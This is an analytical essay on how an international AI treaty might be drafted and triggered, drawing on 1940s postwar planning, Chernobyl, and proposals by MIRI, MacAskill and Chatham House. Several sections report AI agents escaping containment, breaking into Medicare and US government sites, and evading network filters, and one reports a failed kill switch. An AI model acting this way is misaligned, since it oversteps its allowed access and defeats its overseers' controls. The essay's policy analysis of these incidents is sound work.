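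The United States and China would run all this through an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to accompany a book, has a council of fifteen: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. A majority of that council could order a short-notice inspection of an American or Chinese data centre even if the country's government objected. In the later version, the two governments approve such inspections by consensus, so either one seems able to block an inspection of its own facilities, although each would also keep watch through its own intelligence services. A similar question nearly broke up Dumbarton Oaks, and MIRI has so far answered it differently in the two versions.

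Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose something less drastic. Above a certain level of training compute, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They also review earlier proposals, whose lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Drafters therefore disagree by a factor of ten thousand on the central number, which is too much for it to be ready for a treaty.

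International lawyers joined in during 2026. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that company leaders' warnings make legal work urgent. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) continues the proposal, arguing that governments can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

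None of these people has the standing Pasvolsky had. The president asked for his department's draft and initialled it, and Pasvolsky then helped to negotiate it. Harold Koh comes closest, as a former legal adviser to the State Department, but he is out of office. MIRI's annotated treaty opens by saying that its authors are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, and it calls many of its figures guesses. An outside draft can still be useful if officials borrow from it, as they did from the report of Shotwell's commission. But Shotwell also sat on Welles's subcommittee, and there is no comparable official committee on an AI treaty for outsiders to join.

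### Which clauses date fastest

Numerical limits in a draft go out of date first. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to some published estimates, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP written in November 2025 would two years later allow models that needed nine times as much compute when it was written. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so at that rate a developer could build its equal within the limit by early 2027. After five and a half years, the time between the State Department's first committee and the Charter, the limit would be about 420 times too loose.

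Definitions can become outdated nearly as fast. MIRI's annotated treaty counts only methods that change a model's parameters, so a developer could get better results by letting a model think longer, or by running many copies together, without coming near a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether to count the compute used in running models. Inspectors would also have to distinguish chips training a model from chips only running one, which becomes difficult when a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because generating those attempts looks much like ordinary use.

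The choice of members could also become outdated, though probably more slowly, if a third country caught up with the leading two. Rules on voting, disputes and withdrawal should last longest because they depend least on how developers build AI.

### Updating the numbers

Most drafters therefore let somebody revise the numbers without renegotiating the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for a yearly meeting in Geneva and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. In MIRI's agreement, a technical body updates most definitions, and the Executive Council can veto its changes. In an emergency, the director-general can change the main thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

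That last rule is flawed because the council decides unanimously, so either government could let a tighter limit lapse by withholding its consent, and the old, looser limit would return. The version with fifteen members avoids this by letting a majority decide if the council has not reached consensus within 24 hours. But the United States and China are unlikely to sign a treaty that lets other countries change the limits on their most valuable industry in a day.

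The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a middle way. Its executive council can recommend a technical change to the annexes, which takes effect if no member objects within 90 days, so a government that does nothing has agreed to the change. An AI treaty could go further and lower its threshold by a fixed factor every year unless both governments voted to stop it. They would have to guess the factor in advance and might get it badly wrong, but inaction would no longer loosen the limit.

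### Drafting in modules

Drafters can also divide the work so that slow questions don't hold up quick ones. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine framework conventions, treaties in which governments first agree on principles and institutions and then add protocols with specific obligations. This worked fast for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and a protocol in 1987. For the climate, the convention was signed in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997, but it did not take effect until 2005. A delay like the one for the climate would use up all the time that even the longer AI forecasts allow.

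Separate treaties are another kind of module. MIRI expects governments would split its text between several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, so when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, they could assign inspections to an agency that already had staff and experience. The treaty left the details of those inspections to agreements between the agency and each country.

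MIRI also sets out a sequence for AI. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels and tell each other about major training runs, and only afterwards negotiate verifiable limits. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 is a small part of the second stage. A sequence like this gives officials practice, and each step is useful even if the next one fails, but it also makes it easier for governments to stop partway.

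### Interim institutions and AI drafters

An interim institution could build up staff and experience before any treaty exists. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that charitable foundations fund one now, because governments may need years or even decades to set up a permanent body. The interim institution would gather legal and technical experts, develop good practice and help governments keep their rules compatible. Harris and Deb estimate that American foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy, so foundations could afford to fund it.

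But a foundation can't give its staff the right to enter a data centre, and no Chinese official would have to talk to them. Government AI institutes look like a better base, since their employees already work for states that would have to sign an agreement. IFP wants these institutes to develop guidelines and verification techniques together. That would come closer to what Welles had in 1942, when officials did the research that their own government later used.

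AI systems could speed up the writing. *Large Language Models and International Law* suggests that they can produce inventive treaty language and negotiating positions. They could also compare hundreds of earlier agreements in an afternoon, or show how a change to one article affects the others, which the wartime planners had to do by hand. The main risk the paper identifies is automation bias, where lawyers accept a model's account of the law when their own careful work would have led to a different conclusion. Governments might also try to plant their preferred views in the data that models learn from. Negotiators would have more reason to distrust these tools when drafting an AI treaty, because the treaty would restrict the companies that build the best ones.

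The time saved might also be small. The final writing in December 1943 took fifteen days, the president's approval took five weeks, and the quarrel over the veto then lasted for months. Faster drafting would have shortened only the fifteen days of writing. AI could more usefully replace some of the preparation, such as the 123 documents that Welles's subcommittee accumulated in under five months. Officials would still have to read and argue over the results, because part of the value of those documents was that the people who worked through them became the negotiators.

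### Whether the text matters much

Some people who want an AI treaty think this attention to text is misplaced. They argue that governments with a shared goal will work out the wording, and that without one even a good first draft will end up as an empty treaty. Trade negotiators, for instance, usually begin with a general aim and a few points on which they won't give way, and work out the rules as they bargain. The pandemic agreement that governments began to discuss in 2021 also supports this view, since they never agreed on its purpose and it imposes few firm duties. More hopefully, a shared wish to avoid nuclear war led to a long series of treaties that nobody had designed in advance.

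The 1940s partly fit this argument. The Big Four announced their common aim at Moscow in October 1943, before the State Department's group began writing the plan that Roosevelt approved. Jebb, who led the British planning, thought the League's machinery had been almost perfect and had failed because the great powers disagreed on essentials.

Yet governments can share a goal and not discover their disagreements until they try to draft a text. In 1946 the Americans and Soviets both said they wanted to prevent the production and use of atomic weapons, but they could not agree on how for nearly two decades. Washington and Beijing may be in a similar position now, since both endorse human control of AI but neither has said what it would require. MacCarthy and Schonander would, for the moment, keep the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices with no negotiated text. That is easier to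 start, but it would not reveal whether China would admit American inspectors or the United States Chinese ones. A draft of a few pages on inspection and voting would test both governments on that point, and leaving the compute thresholds blank would keep it from going out of date in a year.

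## A clear end point

Even a good draft agreement on inspection and voting is of little use until governments have to decide whether to sign it. During the Second World War, governments knew they would have to decide, because the war would end and someone would have to govern what remained. AI development may never force them to make such a decision.

### End points, deadlines, triggers and focal points

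An end point is an event, such as the defeat of Germany and Japan, that finishes one state of affairs and forces governments to choose arrangements for the next. A deadline is a date by which somebody must act or lose something, such as 31 December 1945, the last day a country could join the IMF as an original member. A trigger is an event or measurement that, by prior agreement, starts a negotiation or an obligation.

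A focal point is a date or fact that parties converge on without negotiating. The economist Thomas Schelling, who made the idea famous in 1960, asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central station at noon.

Victory was an end point the Allies could all plan around without negotiating when "after the war" would begin. It also put a loose deadline on the drafting. But it was not a trigger, because no treaty obliged the Allies to found the United Nations once Germany surrendered. Governments can't easily create an end point for AI by agreement, but they could agree on a deadline or a trigger.

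### What the expected end of the war did

Planners expected the war to end with the Axis beaten and disarmed, Europe short of dollars, and exchange rates in disorder, so they could write their plans for those conditions. In *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, Riddle (1943) treated the Keynes and White plans as evidence that people saw exchange stability as a major postwar problem. In June 1944, Roosevelt outlined the planned council and court in *Statement to the Press by President Roosevelt* and said that all this would become possible "once our present enemies are defeated".

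The war's clear end point also meant that governments could not avoid decisions about the postwar order. Once the fighting stopped, Allied armies would be occupying Germany and Japan, Lend-Lease would have no purpose, and traders would need to know what a pound was worth. A government that rejected every plan would still face these problems, but without rules it had helped to write.

Finally, the Allies had reason to settle while they still needed one another. On 1 January 1943 Roosevelt told reporters that he wanted the United Nations to be as united at the end of the war as they were during it. He expressed hope for the same unity in planning the peace when the Dumbarton Oaks delegates visited the White House in August 1944, according to a newspaper report headed *PEACE PLANS*. After victory each ally had less to lose by holding out, as the Soviet Union did over the IMF.

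### How clear the end was

Nobody knew when the war would end or, at first, who would win. Welles's subcommittee was already at work in the summer of 1942, before the fighting had turned in the Allies' favour, so officials did not need victory to look likely before they started planning.

Governments put more people on postwar planning once they could see the end of the war. In Britain, the departments that would have to carry out postwar reconstruction at home could spare very few staff until late 1942. Churchill announced a four-year plan for reconstruction in March 1943 and appointed a minister for it that November. In his *State of the Union Address* of January 1945, Roosevelt told Congress that there was "no question of the ultimate victory", though he still expected heavy losses.

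Even in the 1940s, forecasts of when the war would end were poor. In September 1944 the American and British chiefs of staff planned on the assumption that Japan would hold out for eighteen months after Germany's defeat, but it surrendered in less than four. The mistake probably helped the UN Charter win approval, because many people still expected a long war in the Pacific when the Senate voted on it in July 1945.

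The planners did not know when the war would end, but they knew what kind of event to expect, and Allied policy had made that clearer. In January 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, which ruled out a negotiated truce that might have left people unsure whether the war was over. Drafters set deadlines by counting from events instead of naming dates. Under the IMF's articles, for example, a country that still restricted payments five years after the Fund began operations had to consult the Fund about the restrictions.

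A clear end point was not sufficient, since the First World War also stopped on a definite day and the Senate still rejected membership of the League. It may not have been necessary either, but the planned trade organisation suggests that it helped. Negotiators finished its charter only in March 1948, after the pressure of the war's end had gone, and Congress never approved it. This is weak evidence, because the trade organisation had other problems.

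### Why AI has no such moment

AI companies release one model after another, each somewhat better than the last, and no release obliges a government to do anything. A government that dislikes a draft agreement can wait another year. People have proposed dividing lines, such as the arrival of AGI, but they disagree about what AGI means, and some will deny that it has arrived long after others have announced it.

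The planners of 1945 were also writing for a calmer period, because the end of the war removed the danger that had occupied everyone. By contrast, if AI systems began to improve AI very quickly, the dangerous period would be starting, and governments would want their agreement in force before then.

The obvious remedy is to agree to act when a model reaches a measurable level of capability. AI companies already do this on their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right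 tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The policy commits the company to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but Fortune (2026) points out that this promise is voluntary.

An OpenAI model reached the Critical level in 2026. In July some of the company's models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. On 7 August OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that Astra did. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that Astra was on the market by 11 September. OpenAI's policy allowed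 the release because the company's leaders can decide that the safeguards are good enough.

In response to the finding, OpenAI put its strictest security rules on all work with Astra, but any effect on governments is hard to find. The federal review of new models was voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and no state had promised to do anything when a model reached that level. Trump and Xi announced their AI dialogue three weeks later, but they had already agreed in May to hold new talks. A capability threshold seems to change behaviour only where somebody has already promised to act on it.

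### MacAskill's convention

In *Idea*, a research note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes to get such a promise from the United States. He is concerned about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI makes technology advance far faster than it does now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, suggests that AI able to speed up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years.

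Under the proposal, governments would first define a threshold that marks the beginning of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had crossed it, guided by benchmarks including tests of AI systems, AI investment figures, and economic statistics. MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that AI doesn't yet pose a serious risk of taking over, and that no country is so far ahead that it can ignore threats from the others. But he also wants it late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI systems can help people think it through.

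The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month when the panel declared that the threshold had been reached, and to holding an international convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, in a way outsiders could verify, and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. MacAskill compares this to the reward of UN membership for joining the war against the Axis. The delegates would draft treaties on topics including limits on AI, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings. He expects that the United States would still be in charge.

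This would serve some of the same purposes as the end of the war. Think tanks and officials would know what they were drafting for, and politicians would have a single event to respond to instead of a gradual process. It would also bring the parties together while each could still hurt the others.

The pause would be much worse at making governments choose. If the month ended without a treaty, American companies would start training again, which is what a confident American government would want anyway. In 1945 no government could respond to a failed conference by restoring the situation of the year before. MacAskill suggests that delegates could extend the pause, but the country best placed to refuse an extension would also gain the most from refusing.

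### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the leading country has little reason to pause. MacAskill answers that a pause would lower the risk that others steal American models, cut off supplies or attack first. He adds that political leaders should be uneasy about an upheaval that could remove them from office, and that they don't act only on narrow national interest, especially when the sacrifice is small compared with the later gains.

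The first reply holds only as far as those threats are credible. The second had a test of sorts in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown and OpenAI had just stopped training its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, reports that Trump nonetheless said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". He does not feel the unease that the argument requires, though another president might. MacAskill's point about the small sacrifice is fair for the pause itself, but it does not extend to the treaties, which would require the United States to give something up if they were to limit its power.

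A related worry is that the treaties would have no force, because the United States would soon be too strong for anyone to make it comply. MacAskill replies that it might comply anyway, or that the delegates could build enforcement into the treaties, for instance by agreeing that all further development happen in an international project. He may be right, but the delegates would then have to work out enforcement, the hardest question, in the one month they have to settle everything.

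The proposal also depends on the speed of the explosion. An explosion that took days would be largely over before delegates arrived, while ordinary diplomacy could cope with one that took decades. MacAskill's best guess is that it would build up over some months or a few years, and he suggests making the pause start automatically at the threshold in case it moves faster. The pause then wouldn't have to wait for delegates to be invited and travel, but the panel would still have to decide whether the threshold had been reached. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had critical capabilities to concluding that it did, even with complete access to the model. An international panel that relied on several companies' cooperation could easily take longer.

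A month is also very short for writing treaties. Bretton Woods took three weeks, Dumbarton Oaks nearly seven and San Francisco nine, and all three started from existing drafts. MacAskill accepts that most of the work on a constitution usually comes before the convention, so his plan would need advance drafting on nearly every subject it covers. "Plan A", a proposal that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed with Semafor in July 2026, allows far more time, with a pause of a couple of years.

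If the American lead were only a few months, giving up one of them might be too much. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, and Epoch AI's estimates support this at the national level, since all of them put the American lead above a month. But a month of lead may be worth more than it sounds. If AI produced a century of progress in four years, each month would bring about two years' worth at today's pace. The loss would be smaller near the start of the explosion, where MacAskill puts the threshold, and it would disappear if China really paused too.

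China could also use the month to steal American models. MacAskill thinks the benefits of taking part would outweigh those of theft. This is his least convincing reply, because a country could do both, and a successful theft might not be discovered until after the convention.

The last problem is that the panel could be wrong. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the note also appeared, worried that experts might declare an explosion because a model had passed some benchmark, even though no explosion was under way, or that governments might wait for a declaration that never came while smaller dangers accumulated. To illustrate the risk of false alarms with invented numbers, suppose that an explosion has a 10% chance of starting in any year, and that the panel would recognise 90% of real starts but also raise the alarm in 20% of the other years. Over 100 such years it would declare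 9 real starts and 18 false ones, so two thirds of its declarations would be mistaken. A stricter panel might raise a false alarm in only 5% of the other years but miss 40% of the real starts. Most of its declarations would then be right, but it would miss 4 of the 10 real starts.

MacAskill says that there is no significant downside to holding the convention if the explosion turns out to be slow. That is true of the month itself, since a false alarm does far less harm than a missed start. But a president who had paused the country's most valuable industry for nothing would find it hard to do so again. The agreement should therefore provide for several pauses from the beginning, so that another is still available after a false alarm.

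Every government and company with something to lose from a pause would urge the expert panel to wait for better evidence, so the panel is more likely to make its declaration too late than too early. A fixed date would avoid the need for a declaration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet after 25 years to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. But for AI, a fixed date could easily fall years too early or too late.

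### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI showed that a developer can stop work on its best models for a short time. After the Hugging Face incident, it cut back what its models could do in its research clusters. It then stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

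The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

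These halts were expensive but bearable. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. ChatGPT and the company's public services kept running during the second pause, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so customers would hardly have noticed it. Stopping a model quickly was harder than deciding to stop it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

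A one-month pause therefore looks feasible for a company that wants one, but it may be harder for states. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and it was waiting for engineers to finish a repair. Delegates at a convention would have no comparable test of when they were done.

Its rivals were also free to carry on. In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, though 北京商报 reports that Anthropic paused non-essential training after escapes of its own. Siddiqui writes that Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, and that agreement might be difficult. If American companies that share a legal system and many worries can't easily stop together, the United States and China will find it harder.

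Outsiders also could not easily check what OpenAI was doing. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, about three weeks after it had done so, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival government could not rely on a pause that might have ended three weeks earlier. In November OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including METR, assess its safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Inspectors with that kind of access could confirm a pause, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept inspectors invited by an American company.

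OpenAI does not think companies can do this alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the leading developers, together with government measures and international collaboration. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If governments made that a legal requirement, training would stop by default whenever a developer lacked good evidence, and no panel would have to announce that an explosion had begun. But such a rule would put pressure on developers at each run, and would give the US and Chinese governments no particular reason to settle their differences this year rather than next.

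## A crisis in place of a war

A disaster might give them that reason. Many people who want an international agreement on AI expect governments to refuse one until something goes badly wrong, and then accept one quickly. On this view, an AI crisis would provide the kind of opportunity that the Second World War provided to create the UN and the IMF.

### How a war differs from a shorter shock

The war frightened governments, and it also finished off the League of Nations, which the UN would replace. Germany, Japan and Italy had left the League in the 1930s, and it expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939. By 1944 hardly any government wanted to save it, and its members dissolved it in April 1946. An AI disaster that lasted a few weeks would leave the UN, Pax Silica, China's WAICO and the national AI institutes in place, all with staff and sponsors who would want a share of the new work.

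The war also changed who had power. By 1945 Allied armies were occupying Germany and moving towards Japan, and Britain could not pay its bills without American money. A shorter shock probably wouldn't shift power nearly as much. If an AI system shut down power grids in several countries for a week, the United States and China would still have most of the world's AI chips and the same reasons to compete.

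Finally, the war held people's attention much longer than most disasters do. Americans fought for three years and eight months, which gave officials time to write and discard drafts and senators time to change their minds.

### Chatham House's argument

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the fullest case for preparing for an AI crisis. It argues that governments can't at present reach a binding agreement on frontier AI, however well designed. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China can't accept outside access to its models' weights and training. Smaller countries mostly want access to AI and worry that strict rules would cost them investment. Regulators also have far less money than the companies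 they would have to check. The European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest data centre companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026.

The study came out in March. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September, which shows that the deadlock was not total. But the channel doesn't limit what anyone may build, so the main claim still looks right.

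A crisis can break a deadlock, they argue, because it makes doing nothing expensive, forces quick decisions and weakens the people who would normally block them. Whether good rules follow depends on four factors:

- Framing: people have to see the event as a shared international threat and not as one organisation's mistake.
- Legitimate authority: somebody must be able to decide quickly, and others must accept that person's or body's right to do so.
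- Existing pathways: there must already be laws, forums or emergency procedures through which a decision can take effect.
- Aligned incentives: enough of the important players must gain from keeping the reform once the panic has passed.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 had all four conditions. Banks failed and credit froze in every major economy at once, so no government could hope to profit from another's trouble, and experts understood how the panic was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. The G20, previously a meeting of finance ministers, became the main forum for economic cooperation, and the Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999, became the stronger Financial Stability Board. Under one reform that would be worth copying for AI, a bank automatically gets closer supervision and has to hold more capital when its score for importance to the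 financial system passes a set threshold.

WannaCry changed much less. In May 2017 this malicious software, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it from spreading that evening by buying a domain name. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks as a result, but little changed internationally, because no international body had the job of dealing with such an attack. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit WannaCry with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace. That seems overstated, since governments had worked out the relevant UN norms by 2015.

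COVID-19 is their example of failure, and it suggests that a crisis can be long and deadly without producing much agreement. The pandemic lasted for years and killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet governments made hardly any lasting arrangements for the next one. They disputed where the virus came from, competed for vaccines, and gave the World Health Organization no power to make them cooperate.

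These cases can't show that the four factors are the right ones, because Wilkinson and colleagues used the same cases to find them.

### Why crises favour bodies that already exist

The study's most useful finding is that crises mostly strengthen bodies that already exist. In an emergency, governments can extend an existing body's mandate within weeks, but a new body needs a treaty, a budget and staff. The UN's founders could start afresh because the war had left no usable predecessor and lasted long enough for them to design a replacement.

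This counts against plans for wholly new institutions, such as MIRI's treaty organisation or Forethought's joint AGI project. If a disaster struck next year, governments would be more likely to turn to the AI safety institutes that several countries already have, or to the UN's scientific panel on AI. People who want something stronger might do better to set up a small, weak version now. The Financial Stability Forum had little power for its first decade, but governments were able to build on it when they needed to.

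Chatham House recommends giving the safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, agreeing beforehand on what would activate emergency powers, and keeping modular treaties ready to use. It cites as a precedent for such treaties the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments agreed. This is good evidence for drafting treaties in advance, but no sudden disaster preceded the amendment, so it also suggests that governments can become willing to agree without one.

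### What governments had ready before Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is probably the best example of a disaster that led quickly to treaties. The Soviet Union took two days to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US General Accounting Office. By then radiation had spread over much of Europe.

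The IAEA had been working on the problem for more than twenty years. Its members called in 1964 for agreements on emergency help, and it sent them model texts in 1967. According to an earlier GAO report, 44 of 56 countries told the agency in 1982 that they might need outside help after a major radiation accident. Experts then wrote two sets of voluntary guidelines for the IAEA. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) covered sending help, and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warning neighbouring countries. Soviet experts attended the meeting that produced the second set.

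Few governments acted on any of this. Writing from inside the agency, Collins, Emmerson and Phuong (1986) explain in *Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance* that governments thought guidance was good to have but that they would probably never need it, so it tended to go unused. Chatham House's explanation, that Cold War tensions had blocked binding agreements, fits poorly with the Soviet experts' part in the drafting. Indifference seems to have been a bigger obstacle than rivalry, and it is much easier for a disaster to overcome.

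After the accident, governments moved fast:

- 21 May 1986: the IAEA's board asked for two draft conventions that took account of the guidelines, as Collins and colleagues report.
- 21 July to 15 August: experts from 62 countries wrote both texts and adopted them by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).
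- 24 to 26 September: a special session of the agency's members adopted both conventions and opened them for signature.
- 27 October: the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect, six months and a day after the explosion. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) followed in February 1987.

The drafters could work this quickly because they reused much of the 1985 guidelines. The guidelines called for a warning when a release might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", and the notification convention uses almost the same test. The guidelines also recommended contacts available around the clock, and the convention made them compulsory. To avoid delay once the text was finished, the drafters let the convention take effect thirty days after only three countries had accepted it.

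### What the conventions left out

Both conventions deal with what happens after an accident, and neither contains rules on how to run a reactor safely. Some members wanted binding standards and compulsory inspections. GAO reports that many others, including the United States, thought these would infringe their sovereignty, cost too much and do little good. In 1983 the IAEA surveyed 62 countries that had or planned nuclear power, and only nine said they had endorsed the voluntary standards or made them a legal requirement. Three of the nine had no working plants.

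The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Even then, the IAEA described the international safety standards as non-binding.

The notification convention also doesn't require countries to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Most of the nuclear powers did not want to reveal military secrets after minor accidents, so the text says only that countries "may" report accidents outside its main list. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to report these voluntarily. Some governments complained that the convention would allow another delay like the Soviet one, since a country has to report only when it thinks a significant release may cross its border.

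Chernobyl therefore led governments to accept, within five months, obligations that experts had already largely drafted and that were easy to meet, but it did not lead them to accept inspectors in their power plants.

Governments also had a common interest in 1986 that they may not have after an AI disaster. According to the IAEA's record, one delegate told the special session that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake. Even a country with safe reactors would suffer if the public stopped trusting reactors in general. An AI disaster might damage trust in the same way, but a government that thinks it is in a race may see a rival's accident as a chance to get ahead.

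### The incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 became public after Chatham House's study, so they provide a new test of its factors. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes several. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Around the same time, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. The other incidents include the Hugging Face attack, the September escape that led OpenAI to pause its training, and escapes at Anthropic.

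OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents that omitted the breach. The Soviet Union disclosed the Chernobyl accident within two days, though it had little choice because fallout had already set off alarms in Sweden. An intrusion by software may leave no sign that outsiders would recognise, so a duty to report matters even more for AI than it did for reactors. Under the nuclear guidelines, governments were at least supposed to agree beforehand on whom to call, but OpenAI and Australia apparently had no such arrangement.

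Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he thought its direct effects were minor. By November his government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But Australia alone can do little about how an American company tests its models.

The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to set up internal controls, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports. Görgen points out that no public authority receives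 those reports or can impose penalties. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry, but did not say what powers it would have.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". But Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth. He said of his talks with China the week before, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

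The incidents lacked all four of Chatham House's factors. The White House treated them as a matter of company conduct, not as an international threat. No international body had authority over them, and the reporting pathway they led to ends at each company's board. Incentives did not align, because the known victims were American or Australian and the American president thought he was winning. This fits the theory, but a simpler explanation fits just as well, which is that the damage was small and nobody died. We can't infer from the response to a few intrusions how governments would respond to a disaster that killed thousands.

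These small incidents may still affect what follows a large one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. If crises strengthen the arrangements that already exist, the next one could well strengthen this industry body and the voluntary commitment. Governments that want public oversight after a disaster would be wise to have a public body already operating.

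### Leicht's case for reacting

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that the conditions for a broad preventive agreement will ever arise. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI, while the countries that might push for an agreement lack both the leverage and the knowledge. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, Leicht expected India and the European Union to contest their placement. They hardly did, which he takes as evidence that their diplomats had not understood what was at stake.

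Timing makes this worse, because treaties take years and governments keep changing their minds about AI while they negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. It almost failed when heads of government started to care about AI, because they had little reason to honour compromises that junior officials had made with other priorities in mind. Negotiators who began a treaty to deal with deepfakes and jobs would have the same trouble if the focus shifted to weapons before they finished.

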